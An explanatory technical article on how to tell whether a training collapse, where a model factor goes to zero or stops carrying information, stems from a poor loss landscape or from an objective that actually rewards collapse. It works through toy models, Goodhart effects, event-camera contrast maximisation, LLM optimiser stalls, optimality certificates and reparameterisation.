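# How to tell whether a training collapse comes from the loss landscape or from the objective itself

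## What does it mean for training to zero a factor, and what could explain it?

Machine-learning systems learn by adjusting their parameters, the trainable numbers inside them, to lower a score called the loss. The loss stands in for something the designer wants. Sometimes training lowers the loss by disabling part of the model. A factor that the designer meant to carry information shrinks to zero or freezes at a constant, and the error that training should have corrected remains as large as before. Researchers call this a collapse. It occurs in models that generate images and text, models that learn from unlabelled data, and systems that learn from rewards.

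Training can collapse because the shape of the loss surface led it to a poor solution when a better one existed, or because no solution has a lower loss than the collapsed one under the objective as written. In the first case, the remedy is to optimise differently, such as from another starting point or with another optimiser. In the second, no change to the optimisation will help, and a stronger optimiser may only find the collapsed solution sooner.

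Suppose a machine has two cameras, each feeding a network that estimates the distance to the same object, and the designer wants the two estimates to agree. The loss compares the estimates after multiplying both by a shared trainable scale s, so if d is the difference between the raw estimates, the loss is ½s²d². If the estimates are 5 metres and 3 metres, then d = 2, and with s = 1 the loss is 2. Training can lower the loss by bringing the estimates together, as the designer intended. It can also lower the loss by shrinking s. At s = 0.1 the loss is only 0.02, but the raw estimates still differ by 2 metres.

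Designers of real systems have to guard against the same thing. *Deep CORAL* (2016) describes a way to train a classifier on labelled data from one source so that it also works on data from another. Part of the loss penalises the mismatch between the features the network computes for the two sources. A network could bring that penalty to zero by sending all the data to a single point, but a classifier can't tell classes apart if all the data has the same features, so the method also trains on a classification loss.

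Loss weights can vanish in a similar way. A model with several tasks has several losses, and training can be allowed to choose the weight on each. In a plain weighted sum, the weights then run to zero, because a task with zero weight adds nothing to the total however badly the model does it. *TRACE* (2026), a method for learning representations of electrocardiograms, shows a safeguard that is still in use. One of its losses runs between 0.02 and 0.05 and the other between 4 and 8. Each gets a weight of 1/(2σ²), with its own trainable σ, and the total also includes log σ for each. A larger σ still shrinks the weight, but it also increases the logarithm. For a loss of size L, the total is smallest when σ² = L, which gives a weight of 1/(2L). This weight stays above zero for any finite loss.

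### Optima, saddles and the path of training

The written objective is the function that training optimises, including every penalty term. For the cameras, it is ½s²d², whereas the designer wanted d = 0. The mismatch d is the intended degree of freedom here, meaning the quantity the designer meant training to adjust to satisfy the objective.

Collapse is an outcome of training in which a factor the model was meant to use goes to zero or stops carrying information. The second condition is needed because a factor that has the same value for every input carries no information, even if that value isn't zero. *REFINE* (2026), on learning representations of trajectories, defines a collapsed representation as one in which the encoder (the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers) gives the same output for essentially every input.

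A global optimum is the best value of the written objective over a stated set of parameters or models, so it depends on which set is chosen. If the designer fixes s at 1, the camera loss has a single optimum, at d = 0, and collapse becomes a candidate only once s is trainable. A local minimum is a point that no small change of parameters improves, though a distant point may be better. At a saddle point, the gradient (the slope of the loss in each parameter) is zero, but some directions improve the objective and others worsen it.

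A collapsed solution can be any of these. *Re-JEPA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of hand tracking from electrical signals in the muscles, gives a two-parameter example. The input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model multiplies it by θ and then by w, and the result should equal the input. At w = θ = 0 the output is always zero and the average loss is ½. Both gradients vanish there, because each contains the other parameter as a factor, so a run that starts exactly at that point never moves. The point is a saddle, because raising both parameters together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. The loss is zero at w = θ = 1.

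Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving every parameter a small step down its slope, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Gradient flow is the idealised path of gradient descent as its step size goes to zero. For the camera loss it obeys two equations:

ds/dt = −s d²  and  dd/dt = −s² d.

Both numbers shrink at once. But the correction to d is multiplied by s², so it shrinks as the scale gets small and stops at s = 0, leaving d at whatever value it has then. This is how zeroing one factor leaves the other unused. In this example, the line s = 0 is an attractor wherever the mismatch is not zero. An attractor is a region of parameter space that training enters and does not leave, whether or not the region is any good.

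### The two explanations, and the cases between them

On the landscape explanation, the intended solution has a lower loss than the collapsed one, but training fails to find it. The collapsed solution lies at a local minimum, or at a saddle so flat that progress nearly stops. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current point, so a better solution elsewhere doesn't affect it.

Objective exploitation means that training collapses because the collapsed solution scores better on the written objective than the intended solution does. The optimizer has then worked correctly, and the objective is at fault. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) describes something close to a pure case. A network learns to encode what a robot or game character observes and, at the same time, to predict the next encoding from the current one and the action taken. If the encoder always outputs the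 same constant, prediction is perfect on any data set and the loss is zero. But the encoder is then useless for planning, which requires telling states apart.

It only comes close because an encoder that kept its information and also predicted perfectly would score zero too. The collapsed and intended solutions would then tie, and something other than the objective, such as the starting point or the step size, would select between them. Small imperfections can break an exact tie. If sensor noise prevents the two cameras from ever agreeing to better than a centimetre, the intended solution keeps a small positive loss at any working scale while the collapsed one still scores zero, so the objective favours collapse.

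A penalty that looks harmless can also break a tie in favour of collapse. *SJEPA* (2026) trains an encoder together with a predictor and penalises complicated predictors to obtain simple laws of motion. The paper proves that if the encoder can output a constant, and the predictor with the lowest penalty leaves that constant unchanged, then the collapsed solution is a global minimiser of the whole loss. An informative encoder can match it only if a predictor with the same minimal penalty predicts the true dynamics perfectly, which is true of few real systems. *SJEPA* therefore restricts the encoder.

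Collapse may also be both the optimum of the objective and an attractor of the training dynamics. The landscape explanation then does not hold, because there is no better solution for training to miss. Collapse still scores best under a new starting point or optimiser, and changing the objective so that it no longer scores best may leave the attractor in place. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues, 2022) solves a linear version of several losses that train a network to give similar outputs for randomly altered copies of the same input. For one family of these losses, a direction in the data collapses once the noise from the alterations, suitably weighted, exceeds the data's natural variation along that direction. This holds at every stationary point (where the gradient is zero), including the global minimum, so reaching a different local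 minimum would not prevent the collapse.

The paper's title reasonably attributes the collapse to the loss landscape, because a loss landscape is the graph of the written objective, including its lowest point. The explanation that competes with objective exploitation is narrower because it requires the landscape to contain a better point than the one where training stopped.

### Where this sits among Goodhart effects

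Objective exploitation belongs to a larger family that goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, quote its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, are more exact. A Goodhart effect, for them, is a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the intended goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four kinds:

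- regressional, where selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise;
- extremal, where selection pushes the system into a region in which the old relationship fails;
- causal, where the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal;
- adversarial, where another agent with different goals breaks it.

Shrinking the camera scale is nearest to the extremal kind. A low loss is good evidence of a small mismatch while s stays around 1, but not near s = 0, where every mismatch gives a low loss. One could also argue for the causal kind, since one of its subtypes is manipulation of the metric alone, and changing s while d stays fixed fits that description well. The adversarial kind does not fit because a scale factor has no goals.

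Collapse at a bad local minimum differs from a Goodhart effect because the proxy also scores badly. Karwowski and colleagues sampled many small simulated environments, drew a true reward and a range of proxies for each, and optimised the proxies under increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. Poor local solutions cannot explain these falls, because the researchers computed every policy with a method that finds the optimum for such environments, up to a small tolerance. Training a deep network doesn't guarantee finding the optimum, so a disappointing result there may be a Goodhart effect or a failure to optimise.

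### A model with two numbers

We can solve the camera example by hand if we reduce it to the scale s and the mismatch d. The intended solution is d = 0, and collapse is s = 0. We can tell the explanations apart by comparing three versions of the loss.

The tie version is the loss already given:

L = ½s²d².

It is zero if either factor is zero, and its value gives no reason to end at one rather than the other.

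In the second version collapse has the better score:

L = ½s²d² + ½λ(d − 2)².

The extra term, with strength λ > 0, penalizes any mismatch d other than 2. It represents a requirement that conflicts with the first term, as would happen if someone had calibrated the two cameras two metres apart and the training labels carried the error. As long as the scale s is not zero, the first term pulls d towards 0 and the extra term pulls it towards 2. Setting s to zero ends the conflict, because the first term is then zero for every d, and d can settle at 2.

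The trap version has a penalty on the scale instead:

L = ½s²d² + ½μ(s² − 1)².

Here μ is again a positive strength. The extra term is zero when s is 1 or −1 and grows as the scale moves away from those values. A designer might add it to prevent collapse, and it does give collapse a worse score, since the loss is now positive at s = 0 but zero at d = 0 with s = 1. However, the penalty depends on s only through its square, so its slope is zero at s = 0. Close to zero, the penalty pushes the scale outwards only weakly while the mismatch term pushes it inwards, and which push is stronger depends on d and μ.

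This penalty has a practical counterpart in normalisation, which many methods use to hold a representation at a fixed length. Ziyin and colleagues model normalisation by adding the squared difference between the average squared length and a constant c. When the representation is a single number and c = 1, their term has the same form as the one in the trap version.

### What each explanation predicts

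Four kinds of experiment can help decide between the explanations. The first compares how the collapsed solution and a comparison solution score on the written objective, where a comparison solution is a non-collapsed one that the experimenter has built or trained by other means. The second is reparameterisation, which describes the same set of models with different trainable numbers. For example, if s = u³ and training adjusts u, every value of s is still available and has the same loss, but the slopes change and so does the path training takes. The third rewrites the objective without moving its optimum. The fourth varies the starting point and the learning rate.

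| Experiment | Trap in the landscape | Objective exploitation | Tie | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare scores | The comparison solution scores better | The collapsed solution scores better | Scores are equal | The collapsed solution scores better |
| Reparameterise the model | Collapse may disappear | Collapse remains the best solution, and thorough training still finds it | Training may end at the other solution | Collapse persists, perhaps at a different speed |
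| Rewrite the objective, same optimum | Collapse may disappear | Collapse persists | Training may end at the other solution | Collapse persists |
| Change the start and the learning rate | Some runs escape, and these have the lower loss | Runs that reach the lowest loss are collapsed | The end point varies and the loss does not | Nearly every run collapses |

The trap column uses "may" because a bad local minimum can survive a given change of parameters or rewriting, so one failed attempt to remove a collapse does not show that the objective is at fault. Conversely, a new parameterisation can make the optimum so hard to reach that a collapse which really is optimal stops occurring. Comparing scores avoids both problems because it depends only on the objective, not the optimiser, but someone has to find a comparison solution good enough to be informative.

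Objective exploitation and the mixed case look much alike in the table, but changing the objective so that collapse no longer has the best score can distinguish them. Pure exploitation should then end under adequate training, whereas in the mixed case the attractor can still capture runs that start near it.

### Why one collapse settles so little

Behind all of this are two separate questions: whether collapse is optimal, and whether training reaches it.

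| | Training reaches collapse | Training does not reach collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse is optimal | Objective exploitation, or the mixed case | The objective favours collapse, but the dynamics lead elsewhere |
| Collapse is not optimal | Trap in the landscape | Ordinary successful training |

A tie lies on the border between the two rows. Some methods that learn from unlabelled data appear to belong in the upper right cell, since they avoid a representation collapse that their objective would reward.

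Observing a collapse identifies the column but not the row. The factor and the gradient both end near zero, as they would at a global minimum, a local minimum or a saddle. The final loss doesn't identify the row by itself, because a value of 0.3 might be the best attainable or far from it. Even the column holds only for that run's starting point and learning rate.

Variational autoencoders compress data into a short random code and rebuild the data from it. In posterior collapse, some or all of that code carries no information about the input, and this can have several causes. *The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) sorts posterior collapse into five kinds. Four occur at the global minimum under one modelling choice or another. In one of these four, the designer has in effect given too much weight to a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution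 is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Another is harmless because the model drops only parts of the code it does not need. The fifth kind comes from bad local minima. Dai and colleagues add that common deep architectures nearly always have a stationary point at a collapsed solution, and that without further detail it could be a saddle, a local maximum or a local minimum.

Identifying which row applies takes a calculation or a comparison. *REFINE* gives a calculation for models that must reconstruct their input: if the representation is constant, the best the decoder can do is output the average of the data, so the mean squared error is at least the variance of the data. Any model with a lower error shows that collapse is not the optimum of that loss. Yang and colleagues extend this reasoning to a loss with several nonnegative terms. If some attainable parameters give a total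 loss below the minimum that a collapsed model can reach on one term, collapse is not globally optimal. They state that this does not guarantee where training will end, and their two-parameter example shows why.

A run that does not collapse is no easier to classify. Yang and colleagues also trained their model without the two explicit penalties that keep its features varied. After fine-tuning, its average error in joint angles on new users was 6.94 degrees, compared with 6.91 with the penalties. Training evidently worked, so we know which column the run belongs in, but not which row. They have not yet measured the quantities that would show whether their condition holds for the pretrained model, and fine-tuning changed the representation before the tracking test.

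## Is the collapsed solution really the best the objective allows?

Finding out whether a collapsed model would have scored better than the one Yang and colleagues trained requires examining the objective rather than the training. The easiest check is to compare the collapsed solution's score with that of one other solution. A more informative test is to start training at the intended solution and see whether the score improves as the parameters move away. A formula for the optimum, or a proof that a particular stationary point is the global optimum, settles the question.

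Finding a non-collapsed model with a lower loss proves that the collapsed model is not optimal. If the collapsed model has a loss of 0.30, a non-collapsed model with a loss of 0.29 is enough, whether it came from a different optimiser, a different training loss or a lucky guess. Failing to find one proves little unless the search was exhaustive, because even if ten attempts all end at 0.31, an eleventh might still reach 0.29. Both losses must be computed on the same data and include every penalty term, and the gap between them must exceed the noise.

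### The check on the two-camera model

In the tie version of the camera loss, both solutions score 0. A square can't be negative, so both are global optima.

In the version that prefers collapse, the loss is ½s²d² + ½λ(d − 2)², which is zero at s = 0 and d = 2. For comparison, we can fix s at 1 and find the best d. The slope in d is then d + λ(d − 2), which is zero at d = 2λ/(1 + λ), where the loss is also 2λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the comparison solution has a loss of 1 and the collapsed one has a loss of 0. One comparison can't show that no other solution beats the collapsed one, but the algebra can here, because both terms are squares and they are both zero only at s = 0 and d = 2.

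Starting at the intended solution leads to the same conclusion. At s = 1 and d = 0, again with λ = 1, the loss is 2. The second term pushes d up, and the first term then shrinks s. The loss keeps falling until gradient flow reaches s = 0 and d = 2, the only point where both slopes are zero.

In the trap version with μ = 0.5, the collapsed solution scores 0.25 and the intended one scores 0, so comparing them shows that the collapsed solution is not optimal. A run that starts at the intended solution stays there, but it would also stay there in the tie, or if the intended solution were a local optimum and a collapsed solution elsewhere scored better. Starting a run at the intended solution is therefore informative mainly when the run leaves.

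Few real objectives can be solved with algebra this simple, though the optimum is known for linear autoencoders and for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For other objectives, researchers have to compare how well collapsed and non-collapsed solutions score. The collapsed solution has scored better in some of these comparisons and worse in others.

### Event collapse: a comparison that favours the collapse

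Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal, called an event, whenever its brightness changes by enough. The event records a position, a time and the sign of the change. When the camera moves, an edge in the scene sets off events along a trail of pixels. Contrast maximisation recovers the motion from these trails. For each candidate motion, it shifts every event back along the corresponding path to a common moment and counts how many land on each pixel. With the right motion, events from the same edge land together and the image of counts is sharp. The usual measure of sharpness is the variance of the counts, so the method searches for the motion that maximises it.

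A toy case with four events and four pixels shows the weakness of this score. If the events are spread evenly, the counts are 1, 1, 1, 1 and the variance is 0. If the events come from an edge two pixels long, the correct motion gives counts of 2, 2, 0, 0 and a variance of 1. Pushing all four events into one pixel gives 4, 0, 0, 0 and a variance of 3.

Shiba, Aoki and Gallego (2022), in *Event Collapse in Contrast Maximization Frameworks*, showed that this happens even when the motion has a single parameter. Their example is a zoom, which moves an event at position x, measured from the image centre, to

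x′ = (1 − th)x.

Here t is the event's time, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and h is the parameter. As h approaches 1, the factor multiplying the latest events goes to zero, so those events pile up at the centre. This is similar to how shrinking s hides the mismatch between the two cameras.

The researchers tested the method on two public recordings from cars driving forward, for which laser scans supply the true motion at each pixel. They used 3.2 million events over 10 seconds from MVSEC and 380 million events over 40 seconds from DSEC. The table gives their results for the zoom with the variance objective. Contrast is relative to leaving the events where they are, and error is the average distance in pixels between estimated and true motion.

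| | MVSEC contrast | MVSEC error | DSEC contrast | DSEC error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events left in place | 1.00 | 4.85 | 1.00 | 5.84 |
| True motion | 1.05 | 0 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Best zoom found, no penalty | 1.90 | 89.34 | 2.58 | 156.13 |
| Best zoom found, both penalties | 1.20 | 3.30 | 1.36 | 6.06 |

On both recordings, the collapsed solution has by far the highest contrast and an absurdly large error. A poor optimiser can't explain this, because the researchers searched by sampling values of h instead of following the slope. Since h is the only parameter, they could also plot the whole objective curve for MVSEC. Without a penalty, the collapsed solution near h = 1 is the global optimum, and the desired one near h = 0 is only a local optimum. Two other common measures of sharpness gave the same result.

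One penalty measures contraction by the divergence of the motion, which is how fast its paths converge, and the other by the shrinkage of small areas. Both ignore mild contraction. The method then minimises −G + λR, where G is the contrast, R the penalty and λ its weight. As λ grows, the desired solution changes from a local optimum to the global one, and the collapsed solution does the reverse. If λ is too large, the data no longer affect the result and the desired optimum disappears as well. The penalties removed the collapse on both recordings, but on DSEC the resulting error of 6.06 pixels is slightly higher than the error from assuming no motion.

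Earlier work often avoided event collapse by starting the search close to the desired solution. Because that solution is a local optimum, a run that starts near it stays there, and an experimenter who used only the starting test might conclude that the objective was sound. *Motion and Structure from Event-based Normal Flow* (2024) calls event collapse convergence to "false-positive minima", which suggests a poor local optimum, and concludes that a quick, deterministic solver is desirable. On the contrast objective, such a solver would reach the collapse sooner, so it would help only if it solved a different problem. *A Chaotic Dynamics Framework Inspired by Dorsal Stream for Event Signal Processing* (2025) describes the variance objective as overfitting the events, which fits the measurements better.

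### The reference gap: a comparison that goes against the collapse

Comparisons have given the opposite answer when a language model does the optimising. The model proposes a candidate, such as a molecule or a piece of code, a program scores it, and the model uses the score to make its next proposal. These runs often improve quickly and then stall. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, asked whether the stalled runs had reached the best available solution or had narrowed to a few design ideas, which they call principles. In this kind of collapse, the variety of principles shrinks even while the candidates keep changing, and no parameter goes to zero.

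Their strong diagnosis has three conditions. The run's best score must fall well short of a reference solution, the search must have narrowed, and progress must have stalled with at least 30% of the budget unspent. For molecules and code, they measure narrowing by an effective count,

N = exp(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of the best candidates that follow each principle. If 49 of 50 molecules share one core structure and the last has another, N is about 1.1 rather than 2.

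Without a reference solution, narrowing and stalling can't show that a run has collapsed, because a successful search also settles on one idea and stops improving. In one task, for example, the optimiser had to choose 4 of the 62 nodes in a social network of dolphins so that their average state tracked that of the whole network. There are only 557,845 possible choices, so the researchers could find the true optimum by checking them all. Runs levelled off early with a narrow pool of nodes. But the average error for every method ended within 5% of the optimum, and one run reached it exactly, so none of the 25 runs counts as collapsed.

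The best known molecule for the molecular task scores 4.699. All 20 runs of the ExLLM optimiser, using four current language models, finished below 4.3. The effective number of core structures among their 50 best molecules fell from around 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. Across all the tasks, 55.3% of the 161 runs met the strong diagnosis and another 23% had limited support.

The molecular reference is a good comparison because it came from earlier runs of ExLLM itself, which shows that the search can reach it. Ran and colleagues also gave some runs a hint 40% of the way through, naming a design principle behind the reference solutions but no actual molecule. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average best score rose from 3.998 to 4.699, so the search had not been at its optimum before the hint. Two of the other models gained nothing from the hint, so for them the evidence of stopping short of the optimum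 is their gap to the reference.

The references may not be optimal, except in the enumerated case. On a GPU-programming task included as a control, all 25 ExLLM runs produced code that ran in less than half the time of an expert's. That left no gap to report, but faster code might still exist, and Ran and colleagues accept that beating an expert does not prove global optimality. Their cut-offs are also working values. One run missed the strong diagnosis because its effective count was 3.010 and the limit was 3.

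### Proving that a stationary point is global

Enumeration is impossible for most trained models, but for some of them a theorem can replace it. Haeffele and Vidal (2015), in *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond*, study models whose output is a sum of components, each built from several factors. In the simplest case each component is a product of two vectors. Training minimises a measure of fit plus λ times a penalty on each component. They prove that a local minimum at which all the factors of one component are zero is a global minimum, under these conditions:

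- The measure of fit is differentiable and convex in the output, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.
- Multiplying every factor of a component by α multiplies both its output and its penalty by the same power of α.
- No component with a nonzero output can have a penalty of zero, or one arbitrarily close to zero, for that output.
- The weight λ is positive, and the convex problem that they use in the proof has a minimum.

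The proof treats the zero component as an empty slot that can hold a tiny copy of any component. Shrinking a component reduces its output and its penalty by the same factor, so the tiny copy has the same ratio of improvement in fit to added penalty as the full-sized component. At a local minimum no tiny copy lowers the loss, so no component would improve the fit by more than the penalty it adds. If the fit term is convex, this rules out a better solution anywhere.

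Take a model that must produce the number 2 as a product uv, with loss

½(2 − uv)² + ½λ(u² + v²).

At u = v = 0 the loss is 2. Raising both u and v to a small ε improves the fit by about 2ε² and adds λε² to the penalty. If λ = 3, the added penalty exceeds the improvement, so zero is a local minimum and, by the theorem, the global one. In that case the objective itself causes the collapse. If λ = 0.1, zero is a saddle, and the lowest possible loss is 0.195.

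Adding a third factor makes zero a local minimum for every positive λ. The product is now uvw and the penalty is ½λ(u² + v² + w²). Setting all three factors to a small ε improves the fit by only about 2ε³, while the penalty grows in proportion to ε². At λ = 0.1, the loss is 2 at zero but about 0.25 at u = v = w = 1.2, so zero is not the global minimum. The second condition fails because the output scales with the cube of the factors and the penalty with the square. Haeffele and Vidal prove that zero is a local minimum of this kind whenever the penalty scales with a lower power than the output, except where zero is itself the global optimum. They point out that deep networks with ordinary weight penalties are a typical case. In this example, penalizing the cubes of the factors' absolute values would make the penalty scale with the same power as the output.

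The trap version of the camera loss does not contradict the theorem, because s is zero at its collapsed solution but d is not, and the penalty (s² − 1)² does not scale as a power of s.

*Structured Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Haeffele and Vidal, 2017) extends the argument to a certificate that can be checked at any point, with or without an empty slot. Any variables outside the factors must be optimal given the rest. Each component must bring a benefit equal to its penalty, and no possible new component may bring a benefit greater than its penalty. For many penalties, any point with zero gradient passes the first two checks. The last check, known as the polar problem, requires a search over all possible components. With one choice of penalty it amounts to finding the largest entry in a matrix, and with another it is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. An approximate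 answer is still useful, because the amount by which the best new component's benefit exceeds its penalty limits how far the loss can be from its optimum. *Wave-Informed Matrix Factorization with Global Optimality Guarantees* (2021) describes a practical model for which the polar problem is tractable, so training can reach a certified optimum in polynomial time.

The certificate is much harder to use for neural networks. The 2015 paper suggests adding a zero component to a trained model and checking whether the result is still a local minimum. But in a standard deep network the component is the whole network, so the experimenter would have to find out whether adding a second complete network alongside the first could lower the loss. It can also be hard to confirm that training has reached a local minimum rather than a saddle.

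### Optimal over what set?

A solution that is best over a large set is also best over any smaller set that contains it. A proof that a constant output is optimal among all functions therefore also applies to the network in use, as long as the network can produce that output, which nearly every architecture can. But a better solution disproves the collapse's optimality for that network only if the network can produce the better solution too.

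The true motion in the event-camera table can move each pixel differently, which a one-parameter zoom can't do. On MVSEC, it is fairer to compare the collapsed zoom with the zoom found using the penalties, whose contrast is 1.20, than with the true motion, whose contrast is 1.05. The collapsed zoom still has higher contrast. The same caution applies to some of the GPU references used by Ran and colleagues. Their optimisers had to write a single self-contained file in PyTorch or Triton, two tools for writing GPU programs, whereas the reference was an expert's library code. Falling short of that code is weaker evidence that the optimiser could have done better than falling short of a molecule it had once found.

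Changing the set of allowed motions can create or remove a collapse. When Shiba and colleagues replaced the zoom with a four-parameter motion that includes zoom, the contrast of the collapsed solution on MVSEC rose from 1.90 to 2.05. When they kept the same variance score but allowed only camera rotations, which can't pile events up, the set no longer contained a collapsed solution. On one sequence, the unpenalised estimate then had a contrast of 1.562, against 1.559 for the measured motion.

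Late in the training of a classifier, the features of all the examples in a class tend to shrink to a single point. This is called neural collapse, and it is usually welcome. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proves for a simplified model that every critical point other than the collapsed global optima is a saddle point, where moving in some direction lowers the loss. The model treats the features of each training example as free variables, as if the network could give any example any features. No real network matches this exactly, so a particular architecture may not have the same landscape.

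Whether a collapsed solution is optimal also depends on whether the loss is measured on the training set or the population. If the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and the loss is the squared error, a network that ignores its input and always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. A network that memorises the training labels has a loss of 0 on the training data, but on new data its guesses are wrong by 2 half the time, for an average loss of 2. Ignoring the input is therefore optimal for the population but far from optimal for the training set. The training set is the relevant comparison when training passes over the same examples many times, while the population is the better guide when every example is new.

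Finally, the constants need to be stated because they can change which solution is optimal. In the product example, zero is optimal at λ = 3 but not at λ = 0.1, so a comparison solution trained with one weight must be rescored with the other. The contrast figures for the penalised zooms do this, since they leave out the penalty.

It also matters whether the designer fixes a quantity or only restricts it. For the camera loss minimized by collapse, the lowest value at a given scale s is 2λs²/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, that is 1 at s = 1 and about 0.02 at s = 0.1. Fixing s at 1 puts the optimum at d = 1. If the designer only forbids s = 0, there is no best solution, because a smaller scale always gives a lower loss.

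## Does the collapse survive when the model is reparameterised and the objective is kept?

Forbidding s = 0 changes the set of models available to training. Reparameterisation is meant to keep the same models and losses, so if it removes a collapse, the collapse must have depended on the coordinates, the numbers that training adjusts. This inference fails if the objective also changed, which happens easily when training uses weight decay.

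### Why gradient descent depends on coordinates

Suppose we measure a distance in centimetres instead of metres. The gradient is then a hundred times smaller, and a step of one unit covers a hundredth of the distance. At the same learning rate, gradient descent therefore changes the distance ten thousand times more slowly.

In general, let p be the original parameters and write p = g(w), where training adjusts w. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of g, with a row for each entry of p and a column for each entry of w. By the chain rule, the gradient in w is Jᵀ∇L(p), where ∇L(p) is the gradient in p. Gradient flow in w is then

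dw/dt = −Jᵀ∇L(p).

A small change in w moves p by J times that change, so

dp/dt = −JJᵀ∇L(p).

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression* (2024) derives the same equation. Training p directly would give dp/dt = −∇L(p), so the new coordinates only multiply the gradient by the matrix JJᵀ. This can speed up some directions, slow down others and mix them.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) traces this dependence to an assumption about distance. Gradient descent steps in the direction that lowers the loss most per unit of distance, with distance measured in whichever parameters it trains. An optimiser that converted its measure of distance along with the parameters would follow the same path in both versions, so reparameterising would reveal nothing about the cause of the collapse.

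The matrix can also be zero, which can create a stationary point that the original coordinates don't have. Gradient flow in p brings the loss ½(p − 1)² to zero from any starting point. If p = w³, the matrix is the single number 9w⁴, which is zero at w = 0. Gradient flow in w that starts at p = −1 therefore approaches p = 0 and stalls there with a loss of ½, even though increasing p further would reduce the loss.

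Whether the matrix vanishes can depend on more than p. If p = uv, the matrix is u² + v², which is 0 at u = v = 0 but 1 at u = 1, v = 0. Both points have p = 0, but training stops only at the first. Gradient flow on any loss that depends only on p keeps c = u² − v² constant, so the matrix equals √(4p² + c²), and the path of p depends on how unequal u and v were at the start. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) identifies a wider class of parameterisations for which the parameterisation and the starting point together determine the rule that p follows.

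### The test on the two-camera model

In the tie version of the camera loss, ½s²d², gradient flow keeps s² − d² constant. If the run starts at s = 1 and d = 2, that constant is −3, so d can't reach zero. The run ends at s = 0 with d = √3, about 1.73.

Now write s = exp(u) and train u and d. The matrix multiplies the movement of the scale by s² and leaves d alone:

ds/dt = −s³d²  and  dd/dt = −s²d.

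Dividing one equation by the other shows that u − ½d² stays constant. It starts at −2, so u can't fall below −2, and the run ends at d = 0 with s = exp(−2), about 0.135. The same start that collapsed before now reaches the intended solution.

In the trap version with μ = 0.5, a run that starts at scale s = 0.3 and mismatch d = 2 collapses in the original coordinates, at d of about 1.97. In logarithmic coordinates, s first drops to about 0.13, but d keeps shrinking. Once d falls below about 1, the penalty pushes s back up, and the run ends at s = 1 and d = 0.

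The version that prefers collapse behaves differently. As d settles near 2, the scale follows ds/dt = −4s³, so it falls as

s = 1/√(8t).

The scale falls much faster in the original coordinates, as exp(−4t). In the reparameterised version it is still about 0.13 at t = 7, almost exactly the value at which it stops permanently in the tie. An experimenter who ended the run there and looked only at the scale would report that the reparameterisation had prevented the collapse. Running four times as long would halve the scale in the reparameterised version and leave it unchanged in the tie. The mismatch would also distinguish the two cases, since it is near 2 in the reparameterised version and near 0 in the tie.

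Training the logarithm of s, with s = exp(u), changes the path and also removes the collapsed solution, s = 0, from the set of models, because exp(u) is never zero. The model can only approach that solution as u goes to minus infinity. Training the cube root of s instead, with s = u³, keeps the collapsed solution in the set, at u = 0.

| Version and start (s, d) | Training s | Training u, s = exp(u) | Training u, s = u³ |
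|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, (1, 2) | Collapses at d ≈ 1.73 | Reaches d = 0 with s ≈ 0.135 | Collapses at d ≈ 1.91 |
| Trap with μ = 0.5, (0.3, 2) | Collapses at d ≈ 1.97 | Reaches s = 1, d = 0 | Collapses at d ≈ 1.95 |
| Collapse preferred, any start with s > 0 | s falls as exp(−4t) | s falls as 1/√(8t) | s falls as (48t)^(−3/4) |

Substituting s = u³ can even introduce a collapse. In the tie, a run that starts at s = 1 and d = 0.8 reaches d = 0 at s = 0.6 in the original coordinates. With s = u³, a run from the same point collapses, because near s = 1 the matrix makes the scale s move nine times as fast but doesn't change the speed of the mismatch d.

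Using the logarithm does not fully solve the problem either. In the tie, the final scale is the starting scale times exp(−½d²), where d is the starting mismatch. If s starts at 1 and d is 4, the scale ends near 0.0003. The mismatch then shrinks at a rate of about one ten-millionth per unit of time, which is hard to tell from a collapse over any realistic training run.

### Penalties on parameters do not carry over

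Weight decay pulls every trainable parameter towards zero, usually by penalising the sum of their squares. Reparameterising the model changes what those parameters are, so keeping the same weight-decay setting changes the objective.

Suppose a model must produce the number 1 as a product p of D weights, with loss

½(1 − p)² + ½γ(w₁² + … + w_D²).

Any value of p is available for every D. For a given p, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights have equal size, and it is then D|p|^(2/D). The penalty on the model itself is therefore

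(D/2)γ|p|^(2/D).

With one weight this is ½γp², which is flat at zero. With two it is γ|p|, which has a sharp point at zero, and with three it rises even more steeply from zero.

| Number of weights | Implied penalty on p | Best p at γ = 0.1 | The zero solution at γ = 0.1 | Best p at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½γp² | 0.91 | Not stationary | 0.67 |
| 2 | γ\|p\| | 0.90 | Saddle | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.5γ\|p\|^(2/3) | 0.90 | Local minimum | 0 |

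Zero behaves as it did in the earlier products of two and three factors. With a target of 1, zero is a saddle of the two-weight model when γ is below 1 and the global minimum when γ is 1 or more. In the three-weight model, it is a local minimum for every positive γ and becomes the global minimum once γ exceeds about 0.40.

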